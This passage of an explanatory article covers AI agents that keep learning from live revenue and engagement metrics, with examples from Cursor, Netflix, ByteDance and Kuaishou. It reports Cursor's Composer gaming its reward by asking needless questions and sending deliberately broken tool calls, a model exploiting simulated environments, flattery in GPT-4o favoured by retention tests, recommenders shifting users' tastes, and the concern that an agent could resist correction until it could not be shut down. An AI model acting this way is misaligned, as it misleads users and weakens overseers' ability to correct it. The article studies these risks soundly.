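# Risks of AI agents that keep learning from live revenue and engagement signals

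## How an agent learns from live metrics

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as playing a song, quoting a price or suggesting a line of code. Most agents built with machine learning acquire their behaviour in training and keep it unchanged while people use them. Others keep learning after deployment, and what they learn carries over into their later behaviour. This is called continual learning. These agents learn from live metrics, which are numbers that a company measures on its real users or customers during deployment, such as clicks, sales, ratings and return visits. Recommendation and advertising systems have worked this way for years, and in 2025 the software company Cursor described doing the same with a language model that completes code.

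People who build and study AI agents disagree about whether agents should learn from live metrics. Some consider real users the best source of correction. Others expect an agent that learns from people's reactions to end up influencing those people. Many safety researchers would prefer that evaluators test a fixed version before anyone uses it.

### Frozen, retrained and continually updated systems

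The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in the article *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, describes the four stages a large language model usually passes through: train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. This is offline training, which happens before release on a fixed dataset or in a simulator. The developer then stops adjusting the weights, evaluators test the model, and users receive that same model. The article compares this cycle with continual learning, using an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. In the usual cycle, programmers use the same CodeBot for months while its developer collects feedback, trains a second version and evaluates it. Under continual learning, every suggestion that a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects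 changes the deployed CodeBot's weights, and by month six it differs from the one the evaluators tested.

Periodic retraining lies between these two, because usage data shapes the model only through separate releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT over about a year. After training, each candidate went through offline evaluations, hands-on trials by internal experts, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. The April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learned from. A rating could therefore change ChatGPT's behaviour only after a training run, these checks and a human decision to launch.

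*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that composes the Netflix homepage. Netflix periodically runs a large training pass on a long stretch of viewing history and updates the model daily in between. Each daily update starts from the previous day's checkpoint (a saved version of the model's parameters) and mixes the latest day's data with a sample of older data. The older data help prevent catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite what they learned earlier.

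*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which a model first trains on stored data and then keeps training after it goes live. One set of machines learns from user actions as they arrive and, every few minutes, sends the changed parameters to the machines that answer users. The updates are frequent because, according to the paper, a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender at Yandex Music that also starts from a checkpoint trained offline and then receives updates based on recent listening.

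Retraining and continual learning differ in more than speed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) excludes new version releases from its definition of continual learning because a release is a one-off step by the provider, while continual learning adapts the system continuously and autonomously. A scheduled daily update, like the one at Netflix, is a borderline case.

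### Where the learning persists

Pacchiardi and colleagues also sort systems by where they store what they learn. They call a system frozen if nothing carries over from one exchange to the next. At their first level, CL1, information builds up in the text the model can process at once and disappears when the session ends. At CL2, the system writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory feature or a file of notes, and reads from it in later sessions, while its parameters stay fixed. At CL3, the parameters change. One product can combine all three levels.

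Where an agent stores what it has learned affects how easily engineers can undo it. They can delete a harmful entry from a memory store, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody has a reliable method for removing only a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

The first two levels are already common in chatbots but do not yet work especially well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading language models on sequences of tasks where earlier experience should help with later ones. The agents often read too much into their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier, and dedicated memory systems did worse than leaving the history in the model's context.

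Live metrics have most of their effect at CL3, usually on a model that many people share. Continual learning can run separately for each user, but ByteDance, Netflix and Cursor each update a shared model, so one person's click can change what a stranger sees.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, is a simple example. It suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model is the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses what to do. The reward is the number that training tries to increase. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A policy that maximises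 this reward will show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above one in four and otherwise show nothing. This threshold follows from the reward values rather than from any instruction to the model, so different values could have made Tab show suggestions more or less often.

The training method lets the model vary its suggestions at random, records which ones programmers accept, and adjusts the weights to make the rewarded kind more likely. This random variation is a form of exploration, which means trying options of uncertain value to learn about them. The method needs on-policy data, meaning data generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. Once the weights change, the earlier data are no longer on-policy, so Cursor has to put the new checkpoint in front of users to collect more. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab. *Improving Composer through real-time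 RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a round takes about five hours for Composer, Cursor's larger coding agent.

Acceptance is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the company actually wants, which is presumably good code written with less effort. How good a proxy it is depends on small decisions about how to measure it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a reconstruction of Cursor's method with open-source tools, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer stops to answer the phone, the suggestion on the screen is therefore counted as rejected. The team had too few real users for its own experiment and had another language model grade the completions, so its results are not evidence about learning from people. Researchers call it reward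 hacking when a policy raises its reward in a way that the designers did not want.

Rewards of this kind exist only for outputs that somebody has seen. To score other outputs, developers train a reward model to predict the feedback that those outputs would receive. Wang and colleagues distinguish this model from Netflix's reward system, which scores observed behaviour. A series that a viewer watches in one night scores higher than a film that the viewer leaves after ten minutes, and a title that the viewer abandons gets a negative score. The reward model estimates the total reward for a homepage that no viewer has seen. Because it was trained on pages that the existing system produced, its estimates are most reliable for similar pages, and Wang and colleagues penalise the policy for producing very different ones. They had tested the variant that uses the reward model only offline. The version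 that real subscribers saw was trained directly on the observed rewards.

*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selects advertisements for over 400 million users at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The model learns continually from a reward called eCPM, the expected revenue per thousand views. A reward model, trained on advertisements that people saw, scores a much wider set of candidates, some of them random. Kuaishou tests random candidates this way because random choices in the live service would hurt performance. In *TAGR* (2026), a system for Kuaishou's live-stream advertising, the model that proposes advertisements and the reward model that scores them both update from the same stream of data, so the scoring standard changes as the proposing model learns.

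### A/B tests and bandits

Companies normally compare versions of a product with an A/B test, which assigns users to the versions at random and measures the results. Netflix ran five variants of its new homepage model against the old system for 14 days. The best variant raised the company's main engagement measure by 0.24%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17% to 0.30%. In a standard A/B test, each version's share of traffic stays fixed until the end, when people review the results and decide which version to use.

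A bandit algorithm tests options and acts on the results at the same time. It repeatedly picks an option, gets the result for that option only, and shifts towards the options that have done better. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because the algorithm's problem is like that of a gambler facing several machines with unknown odds. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far earns money now but may miss a better machine.

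*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a case with three options. The first two have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes. The third has had five trials and two successes. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the option with the highest estimate, would stay with the first more or less for ever. An algorithm that explores at random would test the second option, which is almost certainly worse than the first, as often as the third, about which little is known. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the results so far. Here those probabilities are 82% for the first option, nearly zero for the second and 18% for the third.

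Online shops have used bandit algorithms for some time. In *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (2018), Hill, Nassif and colleagues used a bandit to assemble a message promoting an Amazon service. After a week, it converted 21% more visitors than the median layout.

### A worked example: two sales messages

Suppose a shop sells one product for $40 and can show each visitor one of two messages at the top of the page. Message A describes the product accurately. Of the visitors who see it, 5% buy, and 2% of those buyers later get a refund. Message B overstates what the product does. Of the visitors who see it, 6% buy, but 30% of those buyers later get a refund.

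| Per 1,000 visitors | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 50 | 60 |
| Same-day revenue | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Refunds | 1 ($40) | 18 ($720) |
| Revenue after refunds | $1,960 | $1,680 |

The shop hands the choice to a bandit that uses Thompson sampling, and the reward is 1 if a visitor buys and 0 if not. For each message the algorithm keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible purchase rate is. Two numbers fix the shape of the curve. Both start at 1, which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible (a uniform prior). For each new visitor the algorithm then does the following:

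1. It draws one purchase rate at random from each message's curve.
2. It shows the message with the higher draw.
3. If the visitor buys, it adds 1 to the first number for that message. If not, it adds 1 to the second.

Suppose each message has had 1,000 visitors and sales matched the rates above. Message A has 50 buyers and 950 non-buyers, so its curve, or posterior, is Beta(51, 951), with a mean of about 5.1%. Message B has 60 buyers and 940 non-buyers, which gives Beta(61, 941) and a mean of about 6.1%. The curves overlap, so either message can get the higher draw. For one visitor, the agent may draw 5.3% for A and 5.8% for B, and show B. For the next, it may draw 5.7% for A and 5.4% for B, and show A. Over many draws, B comes out higher about 83% of the time, so it gets about 83% of the next traffic. If the visitor who saw B buys, B's curve becomes Beta(62, 941) and its share of traffic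 rises slightly. After another thousand visitors at the same purchase rates, B's share would be roughly 87%.

With an even split, the shop took in $2,200 per thousand visitors in same-day revenue, which is the figure on the dashboard, and kept $1,820 after refunds. With 83% of visitors on message B, same-day revenue rises to about $2,330 per thousand visitors, but the shop keeps only about $1,730 after refunds.

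No one told the system to mislead. Someone wrote an overstated message and included it among the options, perhaps without much thought, and the algorithm responded to its reward as designed. It stores four numbers, none of which measures accuracy or refunds. If the shop counted only sales that customers kept, the same algorithm would have 49 successes for A and 42 for B, and would send about 77% of the traffic to A, but the shop would have to wait for the refunds to come in.

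### Differences that bear on risk

In offline training, the developer picks the data or pays people to produce them. In a live system, the data depend on who uses it and what it shows them. Once message B gets 83% of the traffic, most new evidence is about B, and the shop learns little more about A. The company can still influence what the system learns by weighting the data. Kuaishou's advertising model gives more weight in training to users with a higher long-term advertising value, and to purchases than to clicks. This makes commercial sense, but it gives some users more influence over the model than others.

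Systems also differ in how long each version lasts, from months for the major ChatGPT updates to a day at Netflix, hours at Cursor and minutes at ByteDance. The consequences of a version's choices may not appear until after it has been replaced. Liu and colleagues note that a user may buy an item days after seeing it, and ByteDance keeps the original record on disk so that it can still match a late purchase to that record. Refunds come even later. If a shop allows refunds for two weeks and its agent changes every two hours, the agent will have gone through 168 versions before the refund period ends on the first sale.

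A feedback loop forms when a system's outputs affect the data it learns from next. Netflix's engineers warn that a model can degenerate if it trains repeatedly on pages that its own earlier versions generated. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish loops in which people react to what the system did from loops in which the system selects its next input, for instance by deciding which tool to use.

The simple form of Thompson sampling leaves out the first kind, because it assumes that each option's success rate is unknown but constant. In simulations with changing purchase rates, *Adaptively Optimize Content Recommendation Using Multi Armed Bandit Algorithms in E-commerce* (2021) found that Thompson sampling shifted traffic more aggressively than two other bandits and could perform worse than the most cautious one. The shop may well cause its own rates to change. Message B's 6% came from visitors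 whom the product had not yet disappointed. As more visitors are disappointed, fewer may buy, but the estimate for B will fall slowly because the counts already include thousands of earlier visitors.

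## The case for learning from real users and real outcomes

The shop in the example lost money because its agent counted sales and ignored refunds. People who favour learning from live use would tell the shop to count refunds and let the agent keep learning. Experts who read the two messages in advance might have disliked message B, but the shop could find out how many of its buyers would want their money back only by selling to real customers.

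In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton make this argument for AI in general. Both are prominent researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. They expect the most capable agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, and much less from text and ratings that people produce.

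### Measured consequences instead of human judgement

Language models start by imitating human writing. Developers then commonly improve them with ratings, for instance by asking an expert which of two answers is better. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement", because the expert decides before anyone has acted on the answer. They think this limits what an agent can learn. If a new strategy works but looks wrong to the raters, the agent gets a low reward and learns to avoid it.

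Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, signals that come from the world after the agent has acted. A language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results, and a health assistant from resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People can supply grounded rewards too, if they report what happened to them. Someone who has eaten a cake knows whether it tasted good, while an expert reading the recipe can only guess. By the same reasoning, a patient's thumbs-up on first reading some medical advice is close to prejudgement, even though it comes from a real user. Their list of possible signals includes error rates and exam results as well as profit, sales, visits and likes, without separating the more reliable live metrics from the less reliable ones.

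Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. The reward was exact in both cases, because fixed rules determine whether a proof is valid or a game is won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems did not progress from such closed problems to open-ended ones with ill-defined rewards. Most commercial uses involve open-ended problems.

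They also argue that continued learning could make agents safer. A fixed system can become unsuited to its surroundings when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, while a learning agent could adjust. It could also detect that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. But they concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

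### How users would steer the reward

An agent that maximises a single measurement is of little general use and may do harm. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a two-level scheme. At the lower level, the agent learns to increase a reward computed from measurements of the world. At the upper level, a neural network trained on the user's feedback determines which measurements go into that reward and how much each one counts.

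Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve their fitness. In a simple version, the reward might be

*r* = *w*₁ × steps + *w*₂ × hours of sleep − *w*₃ × resting heart rate,

where the weights *w* set the importance of each measurement. The assistant tries different exercise plans and learns which ones raise *r*. After a month the user complains of exhaustion. The upper level responds by lowering *w*₁ and raising *w*₂, and the assistant goes on learning with the new reward. The user has given one piece of feedback, while the sensors have given thousands of readings. This is the attraction of the scheme: a small amount of human data guides a large amount of learning that needs no human at all.

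Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people change a target once they see others gaming it. They discuss the thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole planet into them. Under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that point. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on this type of agent, objects that the scheme does not solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of building an agent that pursues what its designers intend. The upper level can only choose among rewards made from the available measurements, and Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent could satisfy every one of them in a way that nobody wants. For example, it could raise the fitness score by forcing the user to exercise. Changing the weights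 would only change which bad plan scores best. Relying on the user's satisfaction would not fix this, because it is also a measurement, and the agent could raise it by pressuring or manipulating the user.

Silver and Sutton would presumably answer that people can correct the reward as they go. Byrnes agrees that engineers can now see an agent misbehave, edit the reward and try again, and expects this to work for some time. But Byrnes thinks the method will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the engineers' corrections as another obstacle. Such an agent might behave well until the engineers could no longer switch it off. One reply is that nobody can sell an agent that cheats, so developers will have to solve reward hacking before agents become that capable. But the commercial incentive is to fix the cheating that customers and testers see, and a fix that works in every tested case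 may fail in an untested one.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people can still correct an agent that anticipates correction. Silver and Sutton give no mechanism for this, and Byrnes does not claim to have one either but thinks one probably exists. A reward that covers only the next hour would give an agent little reason to scheme over months, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider a main benefit of learning from experience.

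### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from rewards at the short end of that range. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that a user's reaction typically arrives within an hour of an edit. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and Bonifacic (2026) reported in November that the product is now Grok Build.

Most of Composer's training happens in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can run hundreds of thousands of virtual computers at once, each with a codebase and the tools Composer has in the real product. The model attempts a task several times, and training favours the attempts that score best for correct and concise code.

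Developers can simulate a computer well, but nobody can simulate the programmer as accurately. Whether a programmer likes the result depends on many things they leave out of the request. In CursorBench, a test set that the company built from its own engineers' sessions, the median request is 390 characters long and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Developers can train another model to simulate the user, but Composer would then learn to satisfy that model, even where that model differs from real people.

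A model may also behave differently in simulation than in real use. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then uses tricks that earn more reward in the simulation. Training on real use avoids this because the training environment is the real one.

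Cursor calls its method "real-time RL". One round runs as follows:

1. The current checkpoint serves users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of this activity (a token is a word or fragment of a word) and turns the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights towards behaviour that earned more reward.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench.
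5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users and the next round begins.

The fourth step means that changes to Composer get some evaluation. But a whole round lasts only five hours, so the tests have to be quick, and they can catch only the kinds of decline that somebody thought to test for.

Cursor hurries in order to keep its data on-policy. For Tab, it traced that need to a result called the policy gradient theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem gives the direction in which to change a model's parameters, θ, so that its average reward, *J*, goes up:

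∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) ]

Here *s* is the situation, such as the code on the screen, *a* is what the model does, *R* is the reward, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model does *a* in situation *s*. Training makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. E is the average over the actions the current model would take. If last week's model asked the user a question in one case out of ten, and today's model does so in one out of fifty, last week's data give questions five times their proper weight. Fresh data also matter in practice, according to Jackson and colleagues, because users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data, and out-of-date data make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

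### What the results show

Cursor's first results came from Tab, a model that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its main fault was that it showed programmers too many suggestions they did not want. Cursor trained Tab itself not to make doubtful suggestions. It could have added a separate filter to hide them, which is how it believes GitHub's rival product, Copilot, worked in 2022. According to Jackson and colleagues, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

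If programmers typed about as much as before, these two changes left the number of accepted suggestions almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers therefore got roughly the same amount of useful help with 21% fewer interruptions. Paid raters would have struggled to deliver this improvement, because only the person typing knows whether a suggestion was welcome at that moment.

Cursor ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. The company's post gives no confidence intervals, starting rates or number of users, so readers cannot judge how precise these figures are. The figures also measure much the same reactions that the training rewards, so an improvement shows that the training worked as intended but is weaker evidence that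 the code got better. The share of edits that survive can also rise because the agent has stopped attempting difficult ones.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer did start to avoid difficult edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid being penalised for a bad edit by not writing the code. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. A question is often the right response to a vague request, and Cursor wanted Composer to ask some. A sound reward would also have penalised unnecessary questions, so that the habit levelled off. Because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive never reversed, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

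The other case involved tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent reads a file or runs a program. Cursor's training system at first threw away any example that contained an invalid call, presumably as useless data. Composer learned to send broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. A task with a 20% chance of success then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than being discarded. A policy that maximises its reward will therefore send a broken call whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

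One fault came from a rule for cleaning data and the other from the formula that turned edits into a score. Neither came from the idea of learning from users. Jackson and colleagues say the model can learn to exploit any stage between the user and the weight update.

### Is each hack a bug report?

Cursor is optimistic about these cases because real users are trying to get work done and will not tolerate cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, and nothing else reveals the problem. With real users, Cursor argues, each attempted hack "becomes a bug report" that helps the company improve its training.

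If a trick annoys users and the reward registers their annoyance, training will remove the trick without any help from engineers. But a model can keep using tricks that the reward does not register for as long as nobody checks another metric. Cursor caught Composer asking too many questions because it was tracking how often the model edited code. Its post does not explain how it found the broken tool calls. Monitoring also finds such faults in simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and one that stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor noticed both and added rewards to discourage this kind of behaviour.

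Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The argument depends entirely on that condition, and users can react only to what they notice. In Composer's case, they had about an hour to do so.

Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other people's records. The programmer tries it and keeps the code. The edit has persisted, the programmer sent no dissatisfied message, and the answer came quickly, so all three of the reported measures look good. By the time somebody discovers the flaw four months later, training has already counted the edit as a success. The reward gives no credit for avoiding flaws that nobody sees. It doesn't favour insecure code in itself, but it could discourage secure code if that takes longer to write or requires more questions.

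The metrics would also miss the colleagues who have to maintain the code a year later and the programmers who give up on the product, since people who have left send no dissatisfied messages. Cursor sells other tools that look for delayed problems. Lalkaka announced two in *Bots for the last mile* in September 2026. One follows a change into live use and flags anything that gets worse, and the other searches a codebase for security flaws. In principle, tools like these could supply a later and better-grounded reward, but somebody would first have to trace each flaw back to the edit that caused it, which is hard once several people and several versions of a model have changed the same file.

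Cursor expects its feedback to become slower anyway. As agents take on longer tasks, users may check on them only every few hours, and will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. Learning from it would make Composer more like the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, and more like those that worry Byrnes. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each would fit its users better but have fewer users to expose its faults.

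### Other rewards from finished work

A programmer's correction of a code suggestion shows what the model should have written, while an acceptance or rejection shows only whether the suggestion was right. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent trained a code-completion model on such corrections. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor. Once the programmer has finished with that spot, the system takes whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the right answer. Another language model trims this to a sensible length, and further checks remove errors, passwords and malicious code.

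Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, the rate was 37.6%, against 25.0% for a model without this training. Tab's results show that a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, so Dong and colleagues go too far in describing such measures as impossible to game. Fewer suggestions probably don't explain Tencent's result, though, because the model's share of all the code that users wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Engineers spent those months reworking how they extracted, filtered and balanced the data, so the gains did not come from a model improving on its own. The main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, and by the definitions used so far, this is offline training on data from real use.

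Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption, that code a responsible professional keeps is correct, has limits. Programmers sometimes keep a quick hack because a deadline is close, and a model trained on that code learns the hack as the right answer. They expect this problem to matter more as models improve.

A company that charges for each case its customer-service agent resolves could train the agent on resolutions or on something else. Training on resolutions would tie the reward even more closely to money, and the result would depend on what counts as a resolution. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, the agent solves 600 problems, 200 customers give up, and 200 ask for a human. If a case counts as resolved when the customer stops writing without having reached a human, the agent gets credit for 800. It could get credit for more by making humans harder to reach. The company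 could instead wait 30 days and count only customers who don't come back with the same problem, but the feedback would then arrive a month late and the count would still include customers who had given up for good.

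## The case that live metrics reward influencing users

A company can correct a metric that credits its customer-service agent for customers who gave up, but even an accurate metric can reward an agent for influencing users. Suppose a news app adds 1 to its agent's reward each time a reader opens an article, whatever the reason, and counts every opening accurately. The agent can increase its reward by finding articles the reader already wants, or by changing the reader, for instance by showing alarming stories until the reader checks for new ones every hour.

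The argument that this is dangerous has four steps:

1. The reward depends on how people react.
2. How people react depends partly on what the agent has already shown them.
3. Some actions can therefore raise later rewards by changing people, and the reward does not distinguish this from serving them better.
4. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so it will favour those actions wherever they pay better.

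The second step is easy to accept, but designers can easily overlook it. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong et al., 2024) points out that standard recommender systems treat viewers' tastes as fixed, although recommendations help to form them. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, because a learning algorithm may never connect an action today with a reward that arrives next month.

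### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second step auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. If a program learns to predict car crashes from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, its inputs have shifted, but the program did not cause the shift. A news app can cause two kinds of shift. It can change who its readers are, as when inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away, and it can change what a given reader wants. Causing a shift can also be the whole purpose of a system, as with a collision alarm that makes the crashes it predicts rarer.

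Krueger and colleagues then distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued, which people often conflate. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

The news app's recommender has an incentive to drive some readers away if others are easier to predict. An algorithm that scores each prediction separately gets no information about who left, so it doesn't reveal this incentive. A procedure that compares whole versions of the recommender after a month might reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not act on the incentive, because it may be too hard to work out which articles make people leave.

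### A test with two numbers

To find out which algorithms reveal such incentives, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks of a single behaviour. In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, X and Y, at every step. It tries to reduce its loss, which is the squared error of its predictions. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But through a hidden link, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for Y, X is exactly 0 at the next step instead of varying.

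Suppose that X and Y otherwise both have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. If it instead makes a worse prediction for Y, just over 0.5, its loss on Y rises from 1 to about 1.25, but starting with the next step, its loss on X drops from 1 to 0.

Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. It adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the loss at the current step, which for Y is towards 0 on average. The calculation does not include the lower loss on X, because that results from a prediction made one step earlier.

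Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop using population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it compares their latest scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each one learns. A learner's prediction for Y may drift above 0.5 by chance. If so, X is easy to predict at the next comparison, so the learner scores well and its copies inherit the wrong prediction for Y. Gradient descent keeps pushing the copies' predictions back towards 0, but the outer loop keeps selecting learners whose predictions have drifted above 0.5.

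With this outer loop, learners often failed the test, even though the loss function never changed. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain a lucky outlier, and with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

In the second test, an agent's reward depended on its previous move. Cooperating reduced its reward by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to ignore future rewards, so it should never have cooperated, but with population-based training it often did. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the test in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop, though only from specially chosen starting conditions. When an agent that mostly repeats its moves cooperates, it has usually cooperated the step before, so it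 credits the current move with points that the previous one earned. Setting an algorithm to ignore the future is therefore not always enough to hide the incentive from it.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, in which several learners work in separate copies of the environment and change places at every step. A learner that makes the wrong prediction for Y then leaves the easy X to whichever learner arrives next. Because the benefit goes to another learner, the outer loop no longer favours learners that cheat in this way. In both tests, context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, with some exceptions in small populations.

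It did not work in a more realistic setting. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that type, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Readers' interests and the mix of readers were therefore bound to shift somewhat, but the experiment found that population-based training added to the shift. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and after a few hundred steps a single type of reader usually dominated the site. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit their influence on readers.

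Context swapping made no significant difference to the shift here. As the copies of the site grew more different, a good recommendation in one was no longer good in another. Real groups of users differ in the same way, so this failure matters more in practice than the success with two numbers. These recommenders were simple, but *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) found that a recommender trained with Q-learning also learned to polarise simulated readers.

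### Whether a company can act as the outer loop

Population-based training needs several versions of a learner, a score for each, and a rule for copying the winners. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that retains the most users has all three. It seems, then, that this selection could reveal an incentive to influence users even if no training run rewarded retention. This is an inference from the unit tests, as Krueger and colleagues did not study companies.

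The closest documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH flattered users and prolonged conversations too much. OpenAI released it anyway, then decided to withdraw it two days later after loud complaints. A comparison that included daily return visits had therefore favoured the flattering version. Selection probably did not create the flattery, though, since OpenAI had also trained the model on users' ratings.

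*SAGE* (2026) describes a more automatic loop, in which an AI agent writes new prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour. Up to three prompts that pass a clinical review are then tested against the current best prompt for about 48 hours, based on the share of users who return the next day. Writing a batch costs about $66, so waiting for users to return limits the pace far more than money does.

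The comparison with population-based training is imperfect. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations to produce failures, while *SAGE* compares at most four prompts at a time, and people can reject the winning prompt. *SAGE* also reassigns users to prompts in each cycle, which is rather like context swapping. If a prompt made people dependent over several months, later prompts would get most of the credit. Within the 48 hours, however, each prompt keeps its own users, so it gets credit for any change that brings them back the next day.

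Slower changes can escape both the selection and the company's attention. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows in a mathematical model that an A/B test tries a new algorithm on the users the old one kept. The test cannot show who would stay after a year with the new algorithm.

Repeated retraining may have a similar effect without any competing versions. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. The system selected only the next video, but its predictions were based on sessions that earlier versions had run. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that if a company keeps retraining a system this way and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that a long-term planner would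 choose. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that audiences change for other reasons, and that real systems filter and reorder the results, so the effect in practice is unknown.

### The dilemma over time horizon

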